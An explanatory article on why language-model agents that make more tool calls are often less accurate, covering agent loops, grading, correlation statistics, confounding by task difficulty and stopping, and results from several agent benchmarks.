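# Why language-model agents that make more tool calls are often less accurate

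## Agents, helper tools and the puzzle of the extra calls

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. On its own it can draw only on its training and the text in front of it, so developers connect it to *tools* such as search engines, calculators, databases and other models. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Willison (2025) quotes a shorter definition from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic, that agents are "models using tools in a loop". According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an agent differs from an ordinary program with a language model inside it because the model directs the process. No programmer has fixed in advance which tool runs when, or how often, so one attempt at a task may contain a single call and another attempt at the same task thirty.

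In many evaluations, the attempts with the most tool calls are correct least often. This is odd, because tool calls are supposed to give the model information it lacks.

### How an agent runs

The usual form of the loop comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who had a model alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation. Their agent answered questions from Wikipedia with three actions: it could search for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. Current agents have many more tools, but the steps are much the same:

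1. The model reads the task, a description of each tool, and the record of everything so far.
2. It reasons in writing, then produces either a tool call or a final answer.
3. If it produced a call, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. The model reads the longer record and goes back to step 2.

The model only emits a structured request, and other code carries out the operation and returns the result, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. Each request contains an identifier, the name of the tool and the input, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The code that runs the tool can also flag a result as an error. A *tool call* is one such request together with its result.

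The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Anthropic's guide to the agent loop estimates that asking which files are in a folder takes one or two calls, while reorganising part of a program can take dozens. Researchers who test agents usually also set a limit. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on one set of questions and five on another. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) allowed eight searches, and *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) capped the loop at 15 messages, after which the model had to answer from whatever it had. A run can therefore be long because the task needed many steps, or because the agent hit the limit without finding what it was looking for.

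In this basic loop, the record only grows. At every step the model rereads all the earlier results, including any that were wrong or irrelevant. Anthropic warns that errors can compound.

### How a run is scored

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the common terms. A *task* is one test with a criterion for success. Each attempt at it is a *trial*, and testers run several trials per task because a model's output varies from one to the next. The full record of a trial (reasoning, calls, results and final answer) is its *trajectory*. A *grader* scores the trial. It may be code that compares the answer with a reference, another language model with a list of criteria, or a person. The *call count* is the number of tool calls in a trajectory, or its average over a model's trajectories. Testers often record it, like the running time, without counting it toward the score.

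The score reflects both the model and the program around it. The program supplies the tool descriptions and the step limit, and both can change how often the model calls tools.

The simplest grading rule gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. An agent that replies "I could not find out" then gets 0, as does one that makes up a wrong answer, and a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being marked correct. Chandradevan and colleagues use a finer scale that separates correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions and trials that end without an answer. *Abstention* means ending a task by saying that the answer is unknown or cannot be found. When the available tools cannot solve a task, abstention is the best result an agent can reach without relying on memory or luck.

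### What different tools return

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave models a web search tool and a calculator. The search tool returned up to five results, each with a title, a snippet and an address. Searches cost money, the results can mislead, and repeating a search may not return the same results. The calculator was free, ran on the same machine and always returned the same result for the same input. It is still difficult to work out which calculation a problem needs and to write it in a valid form. A code runner presents a similar difficulty but can compute many more things.

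A search engine also returns its best-ranked passages even when nothing in its index answers the query, so a failed search looks like a successful one until the agent reads the passages closely. Chandradevan and colleagues take this behavior as their starting point.

A *helper tool* answers questions in words. It may be another model, a human expert or a simulated user. In the benchmark of Gholami and colleagues, for example, a simulated user asks when the "big game" is. The agent cannot see the list of missing details: basketball, Los Angeles, the Lakers, October. It has to ask for them before it can look anything up, and the simulated user gives them in reply.

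Unlike a calculator, a helper accepts ordinary sentences, so an agent can hand it the whole task. Researchers who want to study the agent's own reasoning have to prevent this, and two projects that use pictures do so in different ways.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, paired a text-only model that does the reasoning with a vision model that sees the picture. The vision model receives one query at a time and never the original question or the earlier exchanges. Its instructions allow it to answer questions about whether something is present, its basic properties, its location, simple activities, the wording of text, and the number of objects. It may also give one short overview of the scene. It must reply "I cannot answer this question" to any query that needs inference or outside knowledge.

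Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, relied on their vision model's unreliability instead of such a rule. They asked it each candidate question eleven times and kept only the questions for which it chose the right option between one and five times. An agent that forwards the question unchanged will therefore usually get a wrong answer, although the vision model can still supply useful details. To help the agent judge each reply, they sampled five replies to each query, returned one at random, and reported how many of the five agreed with it.

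### Why more calls ought to help

An ideal reasoner weighs every piece of evidence correctly and ignores what is useless, so one more free piece of evidence cannot lower its expected accuracy. By this reasoning, agents that make more tool calls should be right more often, or at least no less often.

On the questions in *SciExplore* (2026), a test of searching the scientific literature, the systems that searched more were more accurate. Other results do not fit this pattern. On a visual benchmark from Scale AI, the model that made the most calls scored lower than one that made far fewer, and *QREF* (2026) reports that search runs containing ineffective queries were rarely right. As early as 2022, Yao and colleagues noticed that some agents kept repeating their previous thoughts and actions, and that others never recovered from an uninformative search.

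### Two invented runs

In this invented example, a text-only agent must answer a question about a picture: "A bus stands at a stop with a departure board and a clock. Is the bus late?" The correct answer is yes. The agent can send questions to a vision model that sees the picture. This helper is modelled on the one that Li, Lu and colleagues built.

In the first run, the agent sends the helper the question "Is the bus late?" and gets the reply "I only describe what is visible in the picture." It rephrases the question as "Would you say this bus is behind schedule?" and gets the same reply. The agent then reasons that most buses run on time and answers no, which the grader scores 0.

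In the second run, the agent asks, "What departure time does the board show?" and the reply is "9:40". It then asks, "What time does the clock show?" and the reply is "9:52". The agent compares the two times, notes that the bus is still at the stop, and answers yes. The grader scores the answer 1.

Both trajectories contain two calls. The second agent split the question, asked the helper for two facts that anyone could read off the picture, and compared them itself, while the first left that work to the helper.

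### Terms for what went wrong

In a *direct-answer query*, the agent asks the helper to solve the whole task rather than to supply a piece of information. Both queries in the first run are of this kind, despite their different wording. If the helper is reliable and allowed to answer, such a query may be the easiest way to get a right answer. It fails here because of a rule that the agent may not have known about at first.

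A *tool refusal* is a reply stating that the tool cannot or will not supply what the agent asked for. It differs from a technical error, such as a timeout, and from a failed search, which returns irrelevant passages with no sign that anything is missing. After a refusal, an agent can abstain, try something else, or answer anyway, as the first agent did after trying again.

An *unproductive query* returns nothing the agent did not already have. The second query of the first run is a clear case because it returned a sentence already in the record. The first query is harder to classify. If nothing in the tool's description mentioned the rule, the agent learned something from the refusal about how to use the helper. *Toolcompass* (2026) allows an error to count as useful trialing if it reveals something new and relevant about the tool. Its labelling instructions also forbid the labeller to look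 at later actions or the final outcome. This restriction is important for any study of call counts, because if a labeller marked calls as useless because the run ended badly, useless calls would be associated with wrong answers by construction.

*Over-querying* means making calls whose expected benefit to the answer is zero or negative. Wu and colleagues give a way to make "benefit" exact. Let s₀ be the model's score on a task without the tool and s₁ its score when it has to use the tool, both between 0 and 1. The utility of using the tool on that task is

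Δ = s₁ − s₀.

Since s₁ cannot exceed 1, Δ cannot exceed 1 − s₀. A model that would have answered perfectly without a call cannot improve its score by making one, and may lower it. Where calls cost money or take time, a call is worth making only if the gain outweighs the money or time spent. But Δ compares two completed attempts, so the agent cannot know it when deciding whether to make a call. It has to act on an expectation, which is why the definition refers to *expected* benefit.

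Measuring the benefit of a single call in the middle of a run is harder. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a probe that makes the agent choose an answer just before a call and again just after it. A call is helpful if the choice changes from wrong to right and harmful if it changes from right to wrong. Otherwise, the choice stays right or stays wrong. The probe captures only the immediate effect, so it can miss a call whose benefit comes later. In the bus example, the board's 9:40 reading isn't enough to settle the answer, so the agent's choice might well stay the same after the first call, even though the final answer depends on that call.

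Over-querying and unproductive queries often occur together, but they are different. Suppose the second agent had also asked what colour the bus was. The reply would have contained new information, so the query would not have been unproductive, but it could not have helped with the answer. Or suppose the agent had asked for the time on the clock and the helper had replied that glare hid the dial. That query would have returned little, though it was sensible to ask.

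Published definitions of a "redundant" call combine these ideas differently. *ET-Agent* (2026) counts calls that add no useful information. *CostBench* (2025) counts both repeats of a successful call and calls made after the agent has reached its goal. Their redundancy rates are therefore not comparable.

A *justified retry* is another attempt at something that failed, made with some reason to expect a different result. For example, the search engine may have timed out, or the agent may have corrected a malformed argument. A partly random helper, like the one in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, may reply differently the second time, and a rephrased question can expose a contradiction. Even a refusal can justify another attempt. Li, Lu and colleagues chose their fixed sentence to get the reasoning model to break a broad request into simpler ones. The first agent would have made a justified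 retry if it had responded to the refusal by asking about the departure board. Their helper also sometimes misapplied its rule. In a check of 100 cases, its decision to answer or refuse agreed with human judgement in 86%, so it is reasonable to reword a question once if it plainly falls within the rules. The first agent's rewording was not reasonable, because it asked for the same forbidden judgement.

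If the first agent tries four more wordings before it guesses and is still wrong, its call count rises from two to six. The run then adds to a pattern in which more calls go with fewer right answers, although the four extra calls changed nothing. Such a pattern has three possible explanations. The calls may do harm, for instance by filling the record with misleading text. They may be a sign of difficulty, because an agent that is stuck keeps calling. Or weaker models may make more calls, in which case a comparison across models reflects their weakness and not the effect of the calls.

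## What a correlation between call count and correctness can show

Agents tend to stop calling tools once they have an answer, which can also produce a negative correlation between call count and correctness. The size of the correlation is not enough to tell whether it comes from this habit, harmful calls, hard tasks or weak models. The correlation can also have one sign when each data point is a single attempt and the opposite sign when each is a whole model.

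### Two correlations

The *trajectory-level correlation* treats each attempt as one data point. Let xᵢ be the number of calls in attempt i, and let yᵢ be its score, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all attempts. It runs from −1 to 1. Since y takes only two values, the formula reduces to

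r = [(x̄₁ − x̄₀) / s] · √[p(1 − p)].

Here x̄₁ is the average call count of the correct attempts, x̄₀ is the average for the wrong ones, s is the standard deviation of the call count over all attempts, and p is the share of attempts that are correct. Statisticians call this version the point-biserial correlation. A negative value means only that the wrong attempts contain more calls on average than the correct ones.

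A correlation that looks sizeable may still explain little. *Stands to Reason* (2025) used the same coefficient to correlate the length of a model's written reasoning with its correctness on a test of recognising idioms. In the strongest correlation, r was about −0.31, and reasoning length accounted for only about 11% of the variation in correctness.

The *model-level correlation* has one data point per model: its average call count and its accuracy. Researchers compute it with Pearson's formula or with Spearman's, which replaces the values by their ranks. If no two models tie, Spearman's coefficient is

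ρ = 1 − 6Σdₘ² / [M(M² − 1)],

where M is the number of models and dₘ is the difference between model m's rank by call count and its rank by accuracy. Ranks limit the influence of one model that makes an extreme number of calls.

The two levels can disagree because they draw on different variation. If every model makes the same number of attempts, the covariance of calls and correctness over all attempts splits exactly into two parts:

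overall covariance = average covariance within a model + covariance of the models' averages.

The sign of a model-level correlation depends only on how the models' averages vary together. A correlation over one model's attempts reflects only the relationship within that model. Pooling every model's attempts mixes these two kinds of relationship, which can have opposite signs. For example, people who respond faster than others also tend to be more accurate, but a person who speeds up makes more mistakes (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013, *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*). Averaging can also hide a relationship. In an invented data set from *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017), ten people contribute five measurements each. The correlation within people is 0.96, but the correlation between their averages is only 0.13.

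### Agents stop when they succeed

Suppose each call finds the answer with probability 0.3, independent of earlier calls. The agent stops when it finds the answer or after five calls, and a run that never finds it counts as wrong.

The chance that a run succeeds on exactly its kth call is 0.3 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹. Over five calls, the agent succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The successful runs average

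Σ k × 0.3 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹ / 0.83 ≈ 2.3 calls,

with k running from 1 to 5. Every failed run has five calls. The trajectory-level correlation comes to about −0.64, although each call helps and none does any harm.

Here, success determines the number of calls, because it ends the run. This makes long runs look even worse when the data are broken down by length. All the runs with one to four calls are right, while only 30% of the runs with five calls are. Someone who took this as evidence against long runs might impose a limit of three calls, which would cut accuracy from 83% to 66%.

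Real agents cannot always tell whether they have found the right answer, so the pattern is usually less clear. But it does not require any difference in task difficulty or model ability, since all the runs in this example could come from one model on one task.

### Hard tasks take more calls

The next example has two kinds of task and 400 runs:

| Task | Calls per run | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
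| Easy | 1 | 100 | 90 |
| Easy | 2 | 100 | 95 |
| Hard | 5 | 100 | 30 |
| Hard | 6 | 100 | 35 |

Over all 400 runs, the correlation between call count and correctness is about −0.59, but it is about 0.09 within the easy tasks and 0.05 within the hard tasks. In both groups, each additional call is associated with five more correct answers per hundred. The pooled correlation is negative because nearly all the variation in call count is between easy and hard tasks. This kind of reversal between a population and its subgroups is called Simpson's paradox.

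Something similar probably happens in real benchmarks. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a test of travel assistants, uses the number of tool calls as a rough measure of difficulty. On its single-turn tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 74.25 overall but 64.88 on the 50 tasks with the most calls. *Interlock* (2026) measured difficulty from the task itself, by counting the separate requirements that the finished work had to meet. Tasks with more requirements tended to have longer runs, with Spearman correlations of 0.34 for the amount of text and 0.36 for the number of turns.

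*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) reports a reversal in real data. It analyzes 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents, which read, edit and test software, attempted the same 500 programming problems. For all 19 agents, failed runs took more steps, such as opening a file or running a test, than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Every agent also took more steps on the problems that fewer agents solved.

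They then compared successes and failures on the same problem, using the 416 problems that some agents solved and others did not. Successful runs were now longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs, and they were longer on 263 of the 416 problems.

Each agent attempted each problem once, so comparing runs on the same problem means comparing different agents. Strong agents may be both more thorough and more often right, so the reversal doesn't show that longer runs are better. Comparing runs by the same agent controls for ability but not for the difficulty of the problems. The reversal does show that the usual finding, that failed runs are longer, is very weak evidence by itself about whether the extra steps did harm.

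### Weak models and small samples

The table above also illustrates the problem with differences in ability. If we relabel the easy rows as a strong model and the hard rows as a weak one, both working on the same tasks, the strong model averages 1.5 calls and 92.5% accuracy, and the weak one averages 5.5 calls and 32.5%. The model that makes more calls is less accurate, even though within each model the extra call still goes with a small improvement. The weak model may make more calls because it cannot reason its way to the answer, and taking its tools away would not give it the strong model's ability.

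Even without this problem, a model-level correlation is usually imprecise, because studies compare few models. Suppose that r = −0.6 over ten models. The usual 95% interval uses Fisher's transformation, which converts r to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal and then converts the limits back:

tanh[artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(M − 3)].

With M = 10, this is tanh(−0.693 ± 0.741), or about −0.89 to 0.05. The data are compatible with a very strong negative relationship and with none. The same r over 30 models would give about −0.79 to −0.31. Running more tasks gives more exact estimates of each model's call count and correctness but does not add models. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) accordingly labels its weak positive model-level correlation of 0.33 as descriptive, even though each model attempted 1,106 tasks.

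The formula also assumes the models were sampled independently from a larger population. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so five versions of one model provide less evidence than five unrelated models, and the true uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

The grader can also easily distort a correlation over few models. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when agents act on their own and when they check with the user. Ten models first judged proposed actions, such as moving a file to the trash, and then received the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Pochampally compared how often each model judged that it should act with how often its tool call reproduced the proposed action. Pearson's r was −0.74 and Spearman's ρ was −0.76, so models that more often judged that they should act seemed to be worse at producing the action.

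However, the matching rule required every argument of the call to be identical. Two reviewers read a sample of 200 calls without knowing which model had produced each one. The rule had rejected 100 of these, but one reviewer judged 88 of the 100 equivalent to the proposed action, and the other judged 92 equivalent. Many differed only in formatting. When Pochampally corrected the models' rates with the reviewers' judgements, ρ weakened from −0.76 to −0.24, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.04. The corrected figure is rough because it rests on 14 to 18 reviewed calls per model, but the strong relationship clearly depended on the matching rule. A correlation between call count and accuracy could depend on the grader in the same way if an exact-match rule rejected correct answers mainly from the models that make the most calls.

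*DelegationBench* also reports different correlations within and across models. Every model tended to call the proposed tool more often in scenarios where its stated readiness to act was higher, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.75. Across the ten models, stated readiness and the rate of tool calls had a Spearman correlation of −0.49, which nearly disappeared when Pochampally left out the two Gemini models.

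### Wording changes how often models call

A model's tendency to call tools can depend on how the tester phrases the question, although the examples so far have treated it as fixed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show this in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. They gave six open models questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics, and worded each question in five ways that did not mention tools. The tools were ordinary programs whose output did not depend on the wording.

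One item, given in five wordings, asks for the number of heavy atoms in a molecule. Under four wordings, the model Qwen3-8B called the atom-counting tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, it tried to count in prose, ran out of space before making a call, and answered incorrectly. When the prompt included the tool's output, the model answered correctly under all five.

They measured *call frequency*, the share of runs with at least one call, which is a coarser quantity than the call count. Let c be a model's call frequency under some wording, a₁ its accuracy in the runs with a call, and a₀ its accuracy in the runs without one. Then

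accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀).

This is true by arithmetic. The model chose when to call, and the runs with and without calls may involve different questions, so the difference a₁ − a₀ is not the effect of making a call.

On the molecule questions, where a tool could supply the whole answer, models were right in at least 97% of the runs in which they called the tool. Accuracy therefore rose almost in step with call frequency, the reverse of the pattern in many agent benchmarks. Phi-4, for example, called the tool in about half of its runs and got 75% right, compared with 98% when the tool's output was already in the prompt.

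For tables and mathematics, however, where the tools returned intermediate values that the model had to combine, call frequency explained less than a tenth of how the gaps between models changed with the wording. Most models did worse on these questions with tools than when reasoning without them. Tools that always returned "no information" lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so some of the loss came from the tool loop itself.

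Wording could change which model looked better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted a reversal when one model led by more than five percentage points under one wording and trailed by more than five under another. With tools, 4 of the 15 model pairs reversed on molecules, 4 on music and 2 on mathematics. No pair reversed when the models reasoned without tools.

Some of the differences in call frequency came from the wording of the prompt and the format of the calls. On the graph questions, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in nearly every run under one wording and in fewer than a third under another. It called least often under a wording that included a request to give only the answer. When the researchers removed the clauses about output format, the gap between its highest and lowest call frequency fell from 69 percentage points to 9. Those clauses had little effect on other models, and no single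 wording reduced calling in all of them. When the three models tested wrote calls in their own built-in format instead of plain text, they called a tool in practically every molecule run, whatever the wording.

A model's call count and accuracy both depend partly on the prompt, so a model-level correlation between them may weaken or reverse under a different wording.

### Designs that separate the explanations

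The simplest improvement is to run the same model on the same task many times and compare its right and wrong attempts, which holds difficulty and ability constant. To combine many tasks, an analyst can subtract the average call count for that model and task from each attempt's count, do the same for correctness, and correlate the differences. Statisticians call this including *task fixed effects*, and Bakdash and Marusich's repeated measures correlation uses the same idea. In the example with easy and hard tasks, subtracting each group's averages changes the correlation from −0.59 to about 0.07.

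Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) applied this method to written reasoning in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* They collected 16 attempts per question from each of ten models and discarded the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, since correctness on those doesn't vary with length. Among attempts at the same question, shorter reasoning was still associated with higher accuracy for most models. The usual negative correlation can therefore remain after controlling for difficulty, at least for reasoning text.

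A single coefficient can still miss the shape of the relationship. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also measured reasoning length relative to other attempts at the same question. Length hardly mattered on questions that the model nearly always or almost never solved. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt, and lower for attempts that were shorter or longer than that. Pearson's r, which measures a straight-line trend, could be close to zero for such a curve.

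If a task has only one attempt per model, an analyst can adjust for a measure of difficulty z with a *partial correlation*:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

In the same example, let z be 1 for hard tasks and 0 for easy ones. Then r_xy = −0.589, r_xz = 0.970 and r_yz = −0.620, and the partial correlation is again about 0.07. The adjustment removes the whole effect of difficulty only because z captures the entire difference between the groups. A rougher measure would leave some of that effect in the result. *ReasonIF* (2025) used a partial correlation to check whether models that follow instructions while reasoning are also more accurate, and found that the relationship remained positive after adjusting for reasoning length.

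The measure of difficulty should not come from the agent's own calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) checked its difficulty levels by testing six models without tools, which solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) measured difficulty by the number of actions in a reference solution. An analyst should also avoid adjusting for anything the calls change, such as the final length of the record, because this could remove part of the effect under study.

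Confidence intervals also need to account for attempts that share a task. A badly written task affects all eight models that attempt it, so their results are not independent evidence about the effect of task length. *InteractiveWorld* kept all eight outcomes for a task together when it repeatedly resampled its data to estimate uncertainty. Even with 400 fully independent runs, the adjusted correlation of 0.07 in the example above would have an interval of about −0.03 to 0.16.

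Splitting the count by type of call also helps. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that took 37 and 36 steps on the same one-line bug. One reproduced the bug, made a single edit, tested it and succeeded. The other edited repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Across the 19 agents, those that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer problems (ρ = −0.78), while those that spent a larger share of their steps testing tended to solve more (ρ = 0.50). A total that combines edits and tests hides this difference. The correlations still come from comparing different agents, so they may partly reflect ability, and one agent solved 78% of the problems with almost no testing.

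Useful categories of tool calls include new queries, repeats, calls after a refusal and requests for the complete answer. It also helps to count runs that end at the limit separately. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave six models tools that always returned "no information", four of them kept calling until they reached the limit in 17% to 68% of their runs on table questions. Such runs are long and often wrong because the tool is useless, but the correlation alone would make it look as if the calls caused the failures.

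None of these adjustments deals with stopping. In the stopping example, the model and the task never change, yet the correlation is still −0.64. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, discusses a related limit of repeated runs. Lee used a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, and analyzed the 515 model-task combinations that had both successes and failures. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. Successful runs overlapped with this list more than failed runs did, by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1, or by 0.053 after adjusting for run length. Lee argues that the choice of tools causes success or failure, since only random variation separates the runs, but concedes that some unobserved feature of a run could improve both the choice of tools and the outcome.

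A researcher can avoid this difficulty by running an experiment in which each run is randomly assigned a call limit before it starts, and then comparing accuracy between the limits. In the stopping example, limits of one, two, three and five calls would give accuracies of 30%, 51%, 66% and 83%, which would clearly show the benefit of calling.

Randomising the limit can also give an estimate of the benefit per call. Raising the limit from three to five increases the average number of calls from 2.19 to 2.77 and accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. Dividing the accuracy gain by the 0.58 additional calls gives 0.30, the chance of success that the example assumed for each call. The estimate applies only to runs that would have continued past the third call, about a third of all runs. It also assumes that the limit affects accuracy only through the number of calls. That assumption could fail if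 the agent knows its limit and plans around it, for instance by asking broader questions when it has only three calls.

Lee proposes an experiment that copies a run when it is three-quarters finished, lets one copy continue unchanged, and steers the other toward the tools that successful runs use. The same method could test the effect of call count by giving one copy another call and making the other answer immediately. Both copies would have the same model, task and record up to that point, so any consistent difference in accuracy would come from what happened next.

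## What benchmarks have found about call counts and accuracy

The negative correlation between tool calls and accuracy is clearest in agents that search the web, where the same agent tends to make more calls before a wrong answer than before a right one. When researchers compare different models, or count only one kind of call, the correlation is often weak and sometimes positive. In nearly all of these studies, the agents chose how many calls to make, so possible explanations still include how agents decide when to stop, how hard the tasks are, and how capable the agents are.

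### One agent, many attempts

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AgentFounder-30B, an agent that answers research questions with a search engine, a page reader, Google Scholar, a code runner and a file reader. They recorded three attempts at each question in four benchmarks: GAIA (which tests general assistants), the search part of xbench, BrowseComp (whose answers are hard to find on the web) and BrowseComp's Chinese counterpart. They then grouped the attempts by number of tool calls, in steps of eight, and computed each group's accuracy.

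Accuracy generally fell as the number of calls rose, and attempts with more than 40 calls were right 17.5% of the time on average. But attempts with no calls were right 66.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for short attempts that used the tools. Accuracy seems to rise before it falls, though the evidence for the rise is weak. Su and colleagues describe the group without calls as very small, and two right answers out of three would give 66.7%.

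The longer attempts probably came from harder questions. AgentFounder made many more calls on BrowseComp than on GAIA, and its accuracy was 39.9% on BrowseComp and 72.8% on GAIA. Within GAIA, its accuracy fell from 79.5% on the easiest level to 50.0% on the hardest. The agent could also make up to 128 calls per question, so an attempt that never found the answer could continue for many calls.

Comparing the call counts of right and wrong attempts at the same question would have controlled for difficulty, and the model's results varied enough to allow this. In another test, it solved 31.5% of the English BrowseComp questions on a single attempt but 75.8% in at least one of 16 attempts, so many questions must have had both right and wrong attempts.

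Of the attempts that had passed 40 calls without a final answer, 17.5% still ended correctly. A limit of 40 calls would have forced the agent to guess in all of them. In one successful run that Su and colleagues print, the agent took 50 steps to work out which buyer at the Paris Air Show had ordered and taken options on equal numbers of aircraft. At step 49 it wrote that it had enough evidence to answer, and then searched once more. That search was probably unnecessary, but the run was long mainly because the question identified the air show only through indirect clues about a museum and a "citywide nuisance".

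In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted calls in which a main agent hands part of a question to a sub-agent, which is the same model started afresh with only a written brief. The sub-agent does its own searching and returns a report. Correct answers most often involved two or three of these calls on GAIA and xbench, and three to five on the two BrowseComp sets. For wrong answers, the counts were spread more evenly and went much higher. The main agent also took more turns before wrong answers, with a second cluster of wrong BrowseComp answers at around 20 to 30 turns.

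Lan and colleagues put this down to harder questions needing more exploration. They do not test that explanation, but two of their other results make it unlikely that delegation was generally harmful:

- With sub-agents disabled, their model scored 53.3% on the Chinese BrowseComp, against 73.3% with them. Disabling them also left the agent with a single record of limited length, so the 20 points include the benefit of extra room.
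- They tested another model, DeepSeek V3.2, on 200 BrowseComp questions. It scored 47.7% without the delegation tool, 50.0% with the tool and a bare description of its inputs, and 57.7% with full instructions on how to delegate. Under the full instructions it delegated considerably more often. The instructions also asked for fuller briefs and cited sources, so the gain does not measure the effect of delegating more.

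In this system, then, the questions with the most delegation had the worst results, while the configurations with more delegation had the best.

### Searching again or asking the user

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, let agents choose between two kinds of call, a web search or a question to a simulated user. They wrote 211 questions, mainly in Chinese, that take several steps of web search to answer, and made one to three of the steps ambiguous. In one question, they changed a studio's game that had won a particular bronze prize to a game that "won an award", which fits two of the studio's games. The simulated user has a clue that settles which game is meant.

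Models that used tools more were not reliably more accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 used tools relatively often and scored 39.8%, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.8% and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro at 43.1%. Several other models searched frequently and scored poorly.

Questions to the user followed a different pattern, as models that asked more tended to be more accurate. For the ten models with complete results, the published averages give a Spearman correlation of 0.74 between questions asked per task and accuracy. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Ability could explain much of the correlation, since a model that notices an ambiguity may also search and reason better. There were also exceptions, such as MiniMax M2.7, which asked more often than six of the other models but scored only 16.1%.

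Tao and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned the models about possible ambiguity. The average number of questions per task rose from 0.55 to 1.05, and average accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. This is better evidence than the correlation because the same models did the same tasks under both prompts. However, the warning may have changed more than the number of questions the models asked. Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M2.7 asked many more questions after the warning, but each lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

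The most striking figures come from individual steps. Tao and colleagues took 146 ambiguous steps that nine models had all reached and sorted the models' behavior at each one. The averages over the nine models were as follows:

| What the agent did at the ambiguous step | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched at most three times and never asked | 56.5% |
| Searched more than three times and never asked | 51.9% |
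| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that repeated searching does worse than direct guessing, their term for the behavior in the top row, which can include up to three searches. The difference of 4.6 points has the same sign in eight of the nine models, but it is within the margin of error. The published shares imply about 410 steps in the top row and 460 in the middle one, so the margin would be about 6.6 points even if all the steps were independent. The agents probably also searched longest where several candidates looked equally plausible, and those steps would have been harder to guess correctly.

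It is safer to conclude that the extra searches did little good. Agents can learn which of two prize-winning games the user had in mind from the user's clue but not from any web page, and this explains most of the jump to 93.4%. Some of the jump may be a selection effect, because agents asked only where they had noticed a problem.

An agent can depend heavily on its earlier searches and still gain almost nothing from a fifth search for the same fact. Without the search tool, Doubao's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 2.4% and Gemini's from 40.8% to 19.9%.

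### Running code and looking up theorems

Counting two kinds of call separately was also useful in mathematics. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 200 problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, with up to 40 turns per problem. The models had to write each proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. They could call one tool to search Lean's library of proved theorems and another to run Lean code and see any errors and unproved goals.

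Ravi and colleagues found that models that ran code more often tended to prove more theorems. They call the correlation "positive but modest" beside their plot but strong in their conclusion, and they give no coefficient. The milder description fits the exceptions better. GPT-5 solved 17.0% of the problems, the fourth-best result, with very few code runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and solved 4.0%.

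Searches of the theorem library often failed, commonly because a model kept searching for a lemma, or auxiliary theorem, that did not exist. Stronger models tended to start running code early and to search only to fill a gap in a proof.

A failed code run usually points to the faulty line, so the agent can correct it and try again, but a failed search shows only that this query found nothing. The lemma may exist under another name, and an agent that believes it does has a reason to keep searching.

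Lean's checker grades the proofs, so an overly strict matching rule cannot have produced the correlation. Differences in ability could have, since a model that is better at mathematics may run more code because its code is more often worth running. Five of the 13 models belong to the GPT-5 family, so the sample is also less varied than its size suggests.

### When middling models call the most

The number of tool calls does not always rise or fall steadily with model capability. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in conversations with simulated users who were in distress, for example over stress at work. The models could call 31 tools, including maps, weather, news and music search. Mid-capability models made the most calls, while stronger models called less often and more precisely, and the weakest seldom called at all. A correlation coefficient could entirely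 miss this pattern, because calls rise and then fall as capability increases.

These conversations have no right answer, so Sui and colleagues scored the quality of the support and the *hallucination rate*, the share of a model's factual replies that contain a claim it did not get from the user or a tool. Access to tools lowered the hallucination rate for all nine models and improved the quality of support for eight. The rate also tended to fall more for models that made more calls.

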